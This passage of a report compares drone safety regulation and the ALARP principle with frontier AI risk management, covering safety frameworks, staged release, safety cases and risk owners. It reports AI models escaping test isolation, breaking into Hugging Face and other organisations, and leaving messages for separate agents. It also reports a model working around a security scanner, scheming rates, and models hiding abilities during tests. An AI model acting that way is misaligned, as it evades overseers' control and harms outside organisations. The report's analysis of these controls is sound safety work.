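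The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from 1 to 6. The SAIL is unrelated to the SILs in IEC 61508, although both require more evidence at higher levels.

| Ground risk class | Air class a | Air class b | Air class c | Air class d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
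| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In air class c, the level is 4 with or without the company's parachute. If the company uses the parachute and also lowers the air class to b, the level falls to 2.

The SAIL level determines how much the company must prove about 17 safety objectives, such as competent maintenance, trained crew and a reliable radio link. At SAIL 6, all 17 apply at the highest standard. At SAIL 2, six of them are not required, including the one requiring the designer to consider system safety and reliability. The CAA grades each claim on how much the measure reduces risk and how good the evidence for it is, and the lower grade counts. An excellent parachute with poor test records therefore gets a poor grade.

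All of this assumes the drone stays on its route. The company must also consider everywhere the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed (5.4 km here) and show that something, such as a system that ends the flight at the boundary, will keep it from getting there. The less the company has proved about the drone itself, the stronger this containment has to be. If the surroundings average 10,000 people per square kilometre, the blood-sample drone needs medium containment at SAIL 2 but only low containment at SAIL 4. A drone that flies out of its pilot's sight also needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

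### Which inputs are guesses

The crash rate is usually the least certain input. The drone manufacturer Wingtra told EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, that it would need ten drones to complete the test flights for SAIL 3 if each lasted 300 hours. Those 3,000 hours could show a crash rate below one in 1,000 hours if nothing went wrong.

A drone that only just met that rate could still miss the target. A 3-metre drone flying over 50 people per square kilometre is in ground class 4, which gives SAIL 3 in the two lowest air classes. If it has a lethal area of 65 square metres and crashes once in 1,000 hours, it would cause about 3.3 deaths per million hours. Like those in a risk matrix, the bands are wide enough to hide a threefold difference in risk.

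The lethal area comes from a model. For drones between 1 and 8 metres across, EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives

A = 0.6 × [2r(g + s) + πr²]

Here r is half the wingspan plus 0.3 metres for the width of a person. The distance g is how far the drone glides below head height, and s is how far it then slides before it is too slow to kill. The factor of 0.6 allows for obstacles. For a 25 kg drone with a 3-metre wingspan, flying at 35 metres a second, the formula gives 59 square metres if the drone comes down at 35 degrees, the angle EASA assumes, and 24 square metres if it comes down at 60 degrees.

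The CAA starts by assuming that most impacts are fatal, which is cautious for small drones. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), a study of flights over Seoul, uses a death rate of 8–10% for a 1.1 kg drone falling 20 metres.

Population is easier to measure, but it changes during the day. The maps EASA described gave one fixed figure for each area, so a business district would have the same figure at noon and at midnight. The Seoul study used figures that varied with time. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* calculates a death rate along the flight path, so an operator can see which stretch to avoid.

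A tenfold error in any of the three inputs changes the ground risk class by one. The method handles such an error reasonably well over farmland, where the drone may have a large margin, but badly over a city, where the operator has to rely on the crash rate.

### The crash near Coventry hospital

On 25 March 2025, a month before UK SORA took effect, a delivery drone fell into a wood near Coventry. Its crew was preparing for a demonstration flight beyond visual line of sight. The report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) attributes the crash to a software bug and a switch in the wrong position.

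The drone was a Phoenix Wings Orca, a winged aircraft that takes off vertically and weighed 39 kg that day. It was shuttling between a farm and a field beside the hospital. The main pilot controlled it by computer from some miles away. A safety pilot at the hospital could use a handset to take over the flying, release the parachute or "disarm" the drone, cutting power to its motors. The handset worked only at short range.

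On the sixth flight, the drone came within range of the handset about 1.3 km from the hospital. The handset was set to disarm, and the motors stopped almost at once. The drone stalled and fell from 60 metres.

The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and intended its software to ignore a disarm signal until the switch had moved to "arm" and back. In November 2024 it added a filter to remove glitches in the handset's signal, but did not retest the software with a handset already set to disarm. When it ran that test after the crash, the drone disarmed immediately.

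More flying would have been a poor way to find the fault. The drone had completed 119 flights, including five that day, but the fault mattered only if the handset was in the wrong position when the drone came into range. Operators in seven other countries flew the same type, but none used a safety pilot, so their flights could not have revealed the fault. The handset was an extra safeguard, but this crash would not have happened without it.

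Disarming the drone stopped the motors and disabled the parachute, which would otherwise have opened automatically. CHIRP's *DUAS XX30*, a comment from a confidential reporting body, calls this false coding logic that quality control should have found. But the technical manual stated that the parachute worked only when the drone was armed, so this part of the software worked as its designers intended. The mistake was in the design, and the operator had not understood its consequence.

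In its guidance on parachutes, the CAA advises that no single failure should both cause a loss of control and disable the parachute. A parachute that opens in 95% of crashes and prevents 95% of deaths when it opens cuts the risk by about 90%, which is enough for one class of credit. If one crash in five has a cause that also disables the parachute, the reduction falls to 72%.

The parachute might not have worked fully in any case. The drone was cruising at 60 metres, the minimum height its manufacturer gave for the parachute. The parachute also released automatically only once the drone was falling at 2,000 feet a minute, and even in free fall the drone would drop about five metres before reaching that speed. But the parachute's maker specified a minimum of 40 metres, so it would probably have helped.

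The crew's checklist also did not require the two pilots to confirm their switch positions to each other. The only barrier that held was the lack of people underneath. If the wood had 50 people per square kilometre and the lethal area was 65 square metres, the chance of hitting someone was about one in 300, compared with about one in three over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre. But the wood was open to the public, and an outdoor activity centre was 250 metres away. The AAIB thought the drone would probably have seriously injured or killed anyone it hit.

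The manufacturer corrected the filter, and the operator grounded the type until it had completed revalidation. Repeating one known test after changing the software would have cost so little that, under ALARP, nobody would have needed a failure rate to decide whether to do it.

### A fixed target with some ALARP

British drone rules use both approaches. The CAA's *CAP722H* (2023) covers repeatable, low-risk flights for which the CAA has done the main risk assessment. Before flying, the operator must still ensure that every risk it identifies is tolerable and ALARP.

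UK SORA has no such test. Its legal basis, Article 11 of the drone regulation, calls for a target level of safety equivalent to that of manned aviation. The CAA assumes that applications that follow UK SORA meet JARUS's targets. It is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind those targets.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose an operator expects to fly 100,000 hours at exactly the target level of ground risk, which implies 0.1 expected deaths. Parachutes for the fleet would cost £100,000 and prevent 90% of those deaths. At £1m per death prevented and a disproportion factor of two, ALARP would require the operator to spend up to £180,000, so the operator would have to buy the parachutes. Under UK SORA, an operator that already meets the requirements can leave them out.

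UK SORA gives operators a reason to buy parachutes, because the credit for one may lower their assurance level. However, an operator can use the same credit to fly above ten times as many people, which returns the expected number of deaths to what it was before.

This kind of credit also depends on someone checking the equipment. After an earlier accident, AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* found that CAA's guidance did not require a detailed evaluation of onboard systems that operators relied on to reduce serious risks. In 2021, AAIB recommended that the guidance require one. Under CAA's *OA applications at SAIL 1 and SAIL 2*, an operator whose drone weighs more than 25 kg should now have an outside assessor validate any claim that the drone would not break through a roof.

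### Autonomy and machine learning

UK SORA has no separate requirements for autonomous drones. JARUS designed the method for all levels of automation, and the ground risk class is the same whether a person or a computer is flying the drone. None of the 17 objectives mentions machine learning. A company that wants to fly several drones at once has to ask the CAA about a separate application.

A company operating at SAIL 2 could therefore use a neural network to steer its drone without showing how the designer had considered reliability. That is defensible if the route is nearly empty of people and the containment does not depend on the network. Flying over the sea protected people in the same way when Watchkeeper's airspeed software failed.

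It is less defensible once software helps to enforce the limit. The CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026), published in July, changes UK SORA from 1 October. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, an operator can now get a lower ground risk class by using software to cap the drone's speed. The changes also add standards for technical means of detecting people on the ground. If an operator could get a lower risk class by using a learned detector, the number of people exposed would depend on how often the detector missed someone.

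At higher levels, the designer must provide evidence about the software itself. The CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, its guidance on functional tests, warns that hours of operation do not allow an accurate analysis of some systems, including software. It suggests other methods, such as measuring how much of the code the tests exercise and using model checking, which searches a program's possible states for errors. Those methods suit conventional code, but a test can run every line of a neural network's program on a single image and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle another image.

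## Practices that carry over to frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cannot measure how often their models will contribute to serious harm. Four practices from older safety work do not need that figure: following accepted good practice, restricting who uses a model while evidence is limited, writing a safety case for others to challenge, and naming the person who accepts the remaining risk. Some developers already do something like each of these, though most of the evidence that they help is indirect.

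### What the published frameworks share

When HSE judges whether a risk is ALARP, it first checks whether the firm has followed recognised good practice. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the safety framework, in which a company explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies by looking for nine elements in each.

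| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
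| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

An inspector could use the number of companies that have committed to a safety measure as a rough test of whether it is practicable. Eleven companies have committed to protecting their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the twelfth could hardly argue that doing so is impracticable. Eight have accepted conditions under which they would halt development, so a company with no such conditions would have to explain why it could not do the same.

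But a common practice counts as good practice in HSE's sense only if a regulator accepts it, and all 12 companies could share the same weakness. METR's count also covers only what the frameworks contain, so it doesn't show whether the companies follow them or whether the frameworks have prevented any harm.

The law does not yet fill this gap. California requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. Both let the company set the thresholds, so it is easier to hold a company to its promises than to show that those promises are strict enough. OpenAI wants Congress to go further and pass mandatory capability-based safety requirements, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy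 window is open. We need to act*.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare capability thresholds with safety integrity levels (SILs) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They would like industry standards for each hazard, like ISO 26262 in the car industry, and consider the lack of them one of the most significant obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. Without standards, a developer has nothing to derive specific safety requirements from.

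Capability thresholds are only partly comparable to SILs. A SIL sets how reliable a safeguard has to be, whereas a capability threshold describes how much harm a model could help someone do. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the top tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A SIL for a filter on such a model would set how often the filter may let a dangerous request through, which the tier does not do.

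Thresholds at least affect what developers do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, a rating that requires stronger safeguards. But the practice is still changing quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had admitted two weeks earlier that its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them.

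### Acceptable risk and ALARP

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains neither the term ALARP nor any test of gross disproportion. It comes closest in requiring risks to stay within "acceptable levels" and safeguards to be "proportionate to the level of risk". Anthropic also aimed for "acceptable levels" in the version of its policy that METR examined, and OpenAI's older framework requires developers to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk before deployment. In Britain, the ALARP duty covers AI that affects health and safety at work, even if the developer's framework does not mention it.

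An acceptable level is closer to the limits in HSE's framework than to ALARP. Suppose a developer has judged a model's risk acceptable, and an engineer then proposes a £50,000 filter that would stop a tenth of the remaining misuse. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer could release the model without the filter. Under ALARP, it would have to add the filter unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

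Railway companies are also allowed to stop reducing a risk at a certain point, but they define that point with a number, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion operating hours. OpenAI uses what it calls "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Two careful people could reach different judgements, as the two engineers did when they placed the helicopter fault in different rows of the risk matrix.

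OpenAI is stricter than many older industries in one respect. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A developer with poor evidence then has to provide more safeguards, which gives it a reason to collect better evidence.

### Limits on release while evidence is thin

For a general-purpose model, the equivalent of a driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) is a set of limits on who may use the model, what they may use it for, and which other systems it can reach. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out such limits for three stages of a model's life. The summary below is from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In it, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and a "classifier" is a program that judges whether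 a request or action is dangerous.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

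A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolation at that stage. Internal deployment is much riskier because the model can reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

There is some evidence that releasing a model in stages helps. OpenAI describes a model that worked around a security scanner during internal use and wrote openly that it was doing so. The company paused internal deployment and rebuilt its safeguards. Staff use revealed the problem before the public had the model. Testers who examined single actions might have missed it, because each step could look acceptable on its own.

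Early stages can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single internal service for software packages gave them both a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for agents that were supposed to be separate. This resembles the Cambrian signalling failure, in which one program thread both uploaded the speed limits and fed the screen meant for checking them.

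OpenAI now puts three barriers around research models and has its strongest models try to break through them. After its September 2026 pause in training, it added blocks in two independent layers. This follows the CAA's rule for drones, which requires stronger containment when an operator has proved less about the aircraft.

Anthropic applies different limits to different users. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Fable passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic planned to give more users access to Mythos later through a broader trusted access programme.

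The protection from Fable's limit depends on how often a filter misses dangerous requests. A drone that relied on a learned detector to avoid people would have the same weakness. Mythos's limit depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy organisations and on those organisations protecting their accounts, both of which people can check by ordinary means.

Restricting access to a model also reduces risk less predictably than restricting a drone's route. A drone flying over farmland can hit few people. Having fewer users makes it less likely that one of them is malicious, but a single malicious user might still harm many people.

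### Safety cases and independent challenge

A safety case would connect these measures to particular hazards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

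Feakins and colleagues think that earlier work on safety cases for frontier AI used the name but left out much of the practice. They mainly criticise it for concentrating on tests of a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety. A developer that trains a model, fails to find dangerous behaviour and then writes a safety case has skipped most of the safety work.

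One recommended practice is for developers to identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the others and record what remains in a log. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Removing all the relevant knowledge from its training data is impractical, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, including any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

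Feakins and colleagues also outline an argument whose top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two hazards, weapons assistance and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, each with controls for development, deployment and later use. The outline makes gaps easier to see, but a developer could complete every part of it with weak evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10% to under 1%. A model that schemed on 1% of a million daily tasks would still do so 10,000 times a day.

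OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of this criticism because they apply during training. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company wants people to challenge each safety case:

- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.
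- Auditors get enough access to check whether the contents are true.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause the affected runs.

The dissenting report takes little effort and is probably valuable, because it makes a colleague responsible for finding flaws. On the Cambrian line, several outside experts reviewed the project, but nobody had the task of critically examining the detailed requirements of the computer that failed.

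However, a colleague is not independent in the way a railway assessor is. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff and that their former colleagues became afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives only their side, but a dissenting report is of little use if its writer fears for their job.

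David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he wants the company to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

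People outside OpenAI test its most capable models before release, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote their own reports on the Hugging Face incident. Illinois will go further and require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The quality of an outside review depends on the material reviewers see and the questions they ask. Lloyd's Register Rail asked the right question about the Cambrian system, but accepted a review of an unfinished design as the answer. An auditor in Illinois will need access to the finished model and its safeguards. If there are still no accepted standards in 2028, the auditor may also find it much easier to check whether a developer followed its own framework than whether that framework was good enough.

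Nobody has measured how much safety cases reduce harm from frontier AI, and the evidence from other industries is weak. The best reason to write one is that it gives critics specific claims to challenge. The Nimrod's safety case missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, so a case that nobody challenges can be worse than none if it makes people confident that the system is safe.

### ALARP when the possible harm has no limit

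Feakins and colleagues point out that assessing risk by multiplying probability by severity is difficult when a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity appears infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because the risk owner may deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

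ALARP does not help if the developer still multiplies probability by harm. When the harm is infinite, even the smallest reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost can be disproportionate and the developer would have to adopt every safeguard anyone could think of.

Putting a limit on the harm makes the sum finite but hardly more useful, because the result depends on differences in risk reduction that no test of a model could detect. Valuing the lives of eight billion people at £1m each gives £8,000 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of losing them all by one in a million is then worth £8bn, and one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth £8m.

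ALARP is more useful for frontier AI in the qualitative form that ONR's inspectors use, because a developer can answer their questions by comparing safeguards, without calculating with infinite values.

A second problem with deploying a model on these grounds is that a risk can be ALARP and still be intolerable. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is one in 5,000 a year. OpenAI's framework covers incidents of a similar size, with more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses, but sets no maximum frequency. If OpenAI adopted HSE's limit, it could not confirm from experience that the limit was met, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 years without an incident. Someone therefore has to judge whether the risk is tolerable as well as whether it is ALARP.

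### Who accepts the remaining risk

Feakins and colleagues make a "risk owner" responsible for either accepting the remaining risk or spending more on reducing it. The duty holder has the same role in British military aviation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends them, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. A regulator can take action against a named company, but the company's name does not identify who judged the evidence sufficient. The Nimrod Review criticised the RAF's arrangements because they spread responsibility in much the same way.

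The September guidelines come closer to naming a duty holder. 卜 reports that the senior leader in charge of a training run answers directly for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that safety counts in performance reviews. That leader presumably also wants the run to succeed, so it helps that other leaders can veto it. But if three people decline to use their vetoes, each may assume that another has studied the difficult part. One of them should have to accept the risk explicitly by signing a statement that the remaining risk is tolerable and that no further safeguard is reasonably practicable.

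OpenAI already writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This is a good practice to combine with a signature. DE&S similarly ruled in 2013 that a risk in military equipment stopped being ALARP if the programme to correct it missed its dates.

The Watchkeeper losses are a warning against relying too heavily on a named person to manage risk. The drone had duty holders at every level, but nobody told them about the cloud restriction that would have prevented one of the crashes. A risk owner at an AI company would need direct access to test results, incident reports and dissenting colleagues.

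The person also needs a way to stop the model. OpenAI's central control system can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers built a stop function into their programs. For frontier research, output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. Testers can give the order and time the result, which makes this stronger evidence of control than a job title.

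### Refusing a costly safeguard without a probability of misuse

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Most users want to protect their own systems. Some may want to break into hospitals, but nobody knows how many, or how often they would succeed.

A developer can decide whether to send risky requests to a weaker model based on good practice alone, without estimating the risk. Anthropic already does this, and all 12 frameworks that METR compared include protections for deployed models. The developer cannot plausibly call the safeguard impracticable, so it should do the same or something at least as effective.

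It then considers four more measures. The most expensive is having a person approve every request the filter flags. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 falls back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. If the developer has 10 million sessions a week and flags 5% of them, reviewers will have to check 500,000 a week. At five minutes each and £40 an hour, that costs about £87m a year.

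To compare the measures, testers try 5,000 times to get dangerous help from each version of the release. The last column assumes a disproportion factor of ten, so the developer must adopt a measure if the harm it prevents is worth at least a tenth of its cost.

| Version of the release | Attempts that succeed, out of 5,000 | Extra cost a year | Harm prevented a year that would make it compulsory |
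|---|---|---|---|
| A: risky requests go to a weaker model | 400 | Already adopted | – |
| B: A, plus investigators who link related accounts | 150 | £3m | £300,000 |
| C: B, plus identity checks for cybersecurity work | 50 | £8m | £800,000 |
| D: C, plus human approval of flagged requests | 40 | £87m | £8.7m |
| E: C, plus attack-writing functions for vetted organisations only | 10 | £20m | £2m |

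The developer can reject version D in favour of E without estimating the probability of misuse, because E stops more attacks and costs £67m less. This holds whether one user in a thousand is malicious or one in ten million, but it depends on the testers' attempts resembling real attacks.

The developer also has to decide whether to adopt E at all. At £1m per death prevented, stopping one attack every 25 years that would kill 50 people is worth £2m a year. The developer has no evidence that E would prevent less than that, and the burden of proof is on whoever refuses a safeguard, so it adopts E. By the same reasoning, it must also adopt the cheaper measures in B and C.

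The £20m should include any harm the restriction causes. A small hospital may not qualify as a vetted organisation, and its security staff would then get weaker help defending their systems. The developer could reduce this harm by making it easier for hospitals to apply, which would probably be better than giving everyone the full model.

Human approval could still be added to E. It would be compulsory only if, about once every six years, it prevented an attack that would have killed 50 people. The developer might judge that it would not, because few attempts now succeed and hurried reviewers would miss some of them. The developer should record this judgement as an opinion about misuse, even though nobody has put a probability on it.

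The record should therefore contain the options, the test results and costs, the dissenting colleague's objections, and the name of the executive who refused the safeguard. It should also state what would reopen the decision, such as a more capable model, a real case of misuse, or a better filter that flagged fewer requests and so made human approval cheaper. The most urgent of these would be a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's testers found none in Fable 5, according to Forrester. If someone found one for this model and shared it, the figure of 10 successes in 5,000 would no longer be valid, and the executive would have to restrict the model further or withdraw it.

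## What frontier AI lacks that the older practice relied on

Older safety practices can work without a measured failure rate, but engineers usually had other knowledge to make up for it. They had seen similar machines in service, knew where a new one would operate and roughly how many people it could hurt, and could examine a design that had stopped changing. Frontier AI developers have only some of this knowledge.

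| What older practice relied on | How far frontier AI lacks it | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A long record of similar systems | In part | Comparison with earlier models, expert estimates |
| An operating environment that engineers can describe | In part | Isolation, monitoring, lists of components |
| Harm limited by place and number of people | Wholly, for the worst cases | Limits on access, a ceiling on risk |
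| A design that stays still during assessment | In part | Safety margins, repeated checks at set thresholds |
| Assessors who understand the system without relying on the supplier | In large part | Secure access, independent funding, legal protection |

### A short and uneven record

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. One is the lack of a good record. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the incidents that attracted attention. Many safeguards are also too new for anyone to know how well they work in use.

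Developers do have some records. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had left the test environment, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). That is a rate of about one in 47,000 runs, with an upper limit of about one in 18,000 at 95% confidence. But the incidents happened because someone had misconfigured the network isolation for tests with an outside partner. The rate therefore depends on both the test setup and the models' behavior, and would be a poor guide to how often a new model would escape on another network.

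Many developers instead estimate marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline. The railway's reference-system route also relies on comparison, but the older system must have proved acceptably safe in service. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use a variety of baselines, including human performance, a competitor's model and their own previous model. These baselines need not have been shown to be safe. If each of ten successive releases is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth release is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded the first.

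### Test environments that did not hold

A developer should be able to describe a test environment completely, because its own staff or partners build it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found they had been wrong about theirs. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. According to 北京商报, two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them.

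In another OpenAI failure, on 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

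The first assumption was false, but the second was true, because monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Detection protects people only if something then stops the system, as is also true when a driverless car leaves its operating domain.

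OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. It did not restart the affected run but planned a new one with more training against such behaviour, although the old run had already penalised escapes.

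This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had given two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the Astra model might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The September failure supports Ziosi and colleagues' concern that safety cases cannot rule out risks nobody has identified and may create false confidence. Writing the case was still useful because it recorded OpenAI's assumptions. OpenAI could therefore tell which part of its argument had failed, and it had a clear reason to stop.

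The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the summer's breaches. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that these could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act, but the Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers them, the Act will do little about dangers that arise before a model is released.

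After release, the environment is much harder to describe. Other companies build the same model into products for many different sectors, and Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list everything such a product depends on. A proposed AI bill of materials would list the components and their suppliers. That would help people trace a fault, but not predict what users will ask the model to do. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

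### Harm that no location contains

Keeping a drone over farmland limits how many people a crash could hit, but restricting who can use a language model does not limit the number of victims. Someone who gets its help with a biological weapon can use that help anywhere, and the disease may spread to people who have never used AI.

Many ordinary uses of frontier AI are more like older software. If a hospital uses a model only to sort its letters, mistakes would mainly harm that hospital's patients, and the hospital can estimate how many letters a week might go astray. It could then apply ALARP in much the usual way. The company that trained the model also has to consider all the model's other uses.

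Those uses can cause very different kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses, discrimination and loss of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled way to combine these harms into an overall judgement, or even to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Some harm to users also builds up over months of separate conversations, so tests of short exchanges are likely to miss it.

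### A design that keeps changing

A developer can freeze a finished model so that all assessors test the same one. But users may later give it better tools, more computing time or more attempts at a task than the testers did. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that tests therefore show the least a model can do, and criticizes several companies for treating the results as the most it can do.

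The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin to account for this. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and better tools have typically raised scores by 15 percentage points after release. The developer should then add the safeguards once a model scores 35%. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out such margins.

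Safety rules can also go out of date, as OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 did. It required new tests whenever the effective computing power used in training more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that a dangerous ability might appear between two rounds of tests, since nobody knows how often tests are needed.

OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass, so there is not yet any basis for deciding that a developer has failed.

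### Assessors who depend on the developer

Older industries sometimes lacked independent assessors who understood the system. The panel investigating Watchkeeper could read the landing logic only under the manufacturers' supervision. But that logic was a set of written rules, and once the panel had seen them, it could work out why the aircraft had registered a landing at 325 feet. A frontier model has no such rules to inspect, and Collman and colleagues say that even the companies that make it poorly understand how it works. They add that a capable model may hide its abilities during a test, a problem that does not arise when testing a relief valve.

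Outside assessors also often have limited access. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that testing a model's outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous assessment. They also cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and might have been able to block publication of bad results. The European Commission sent the companies requests for information in October and has so far worked from their own accounts of the breaches.

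Most of these problems have proposed solutions. Assessors could examine a model's internal workings in a secure facility without being able to copy it. A regulator could keep a list of auditors, rotate them and pay them from a common fund, and the law could protect people who test models in good faith. These measures would make assessors more independent but would not give anyone an understanding of the model that its developer lacks. Gaining that understanding requires research, and in the meantime assessors will have to rely more on containment and limits they can check.

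### Why a ceiling has to come before cost

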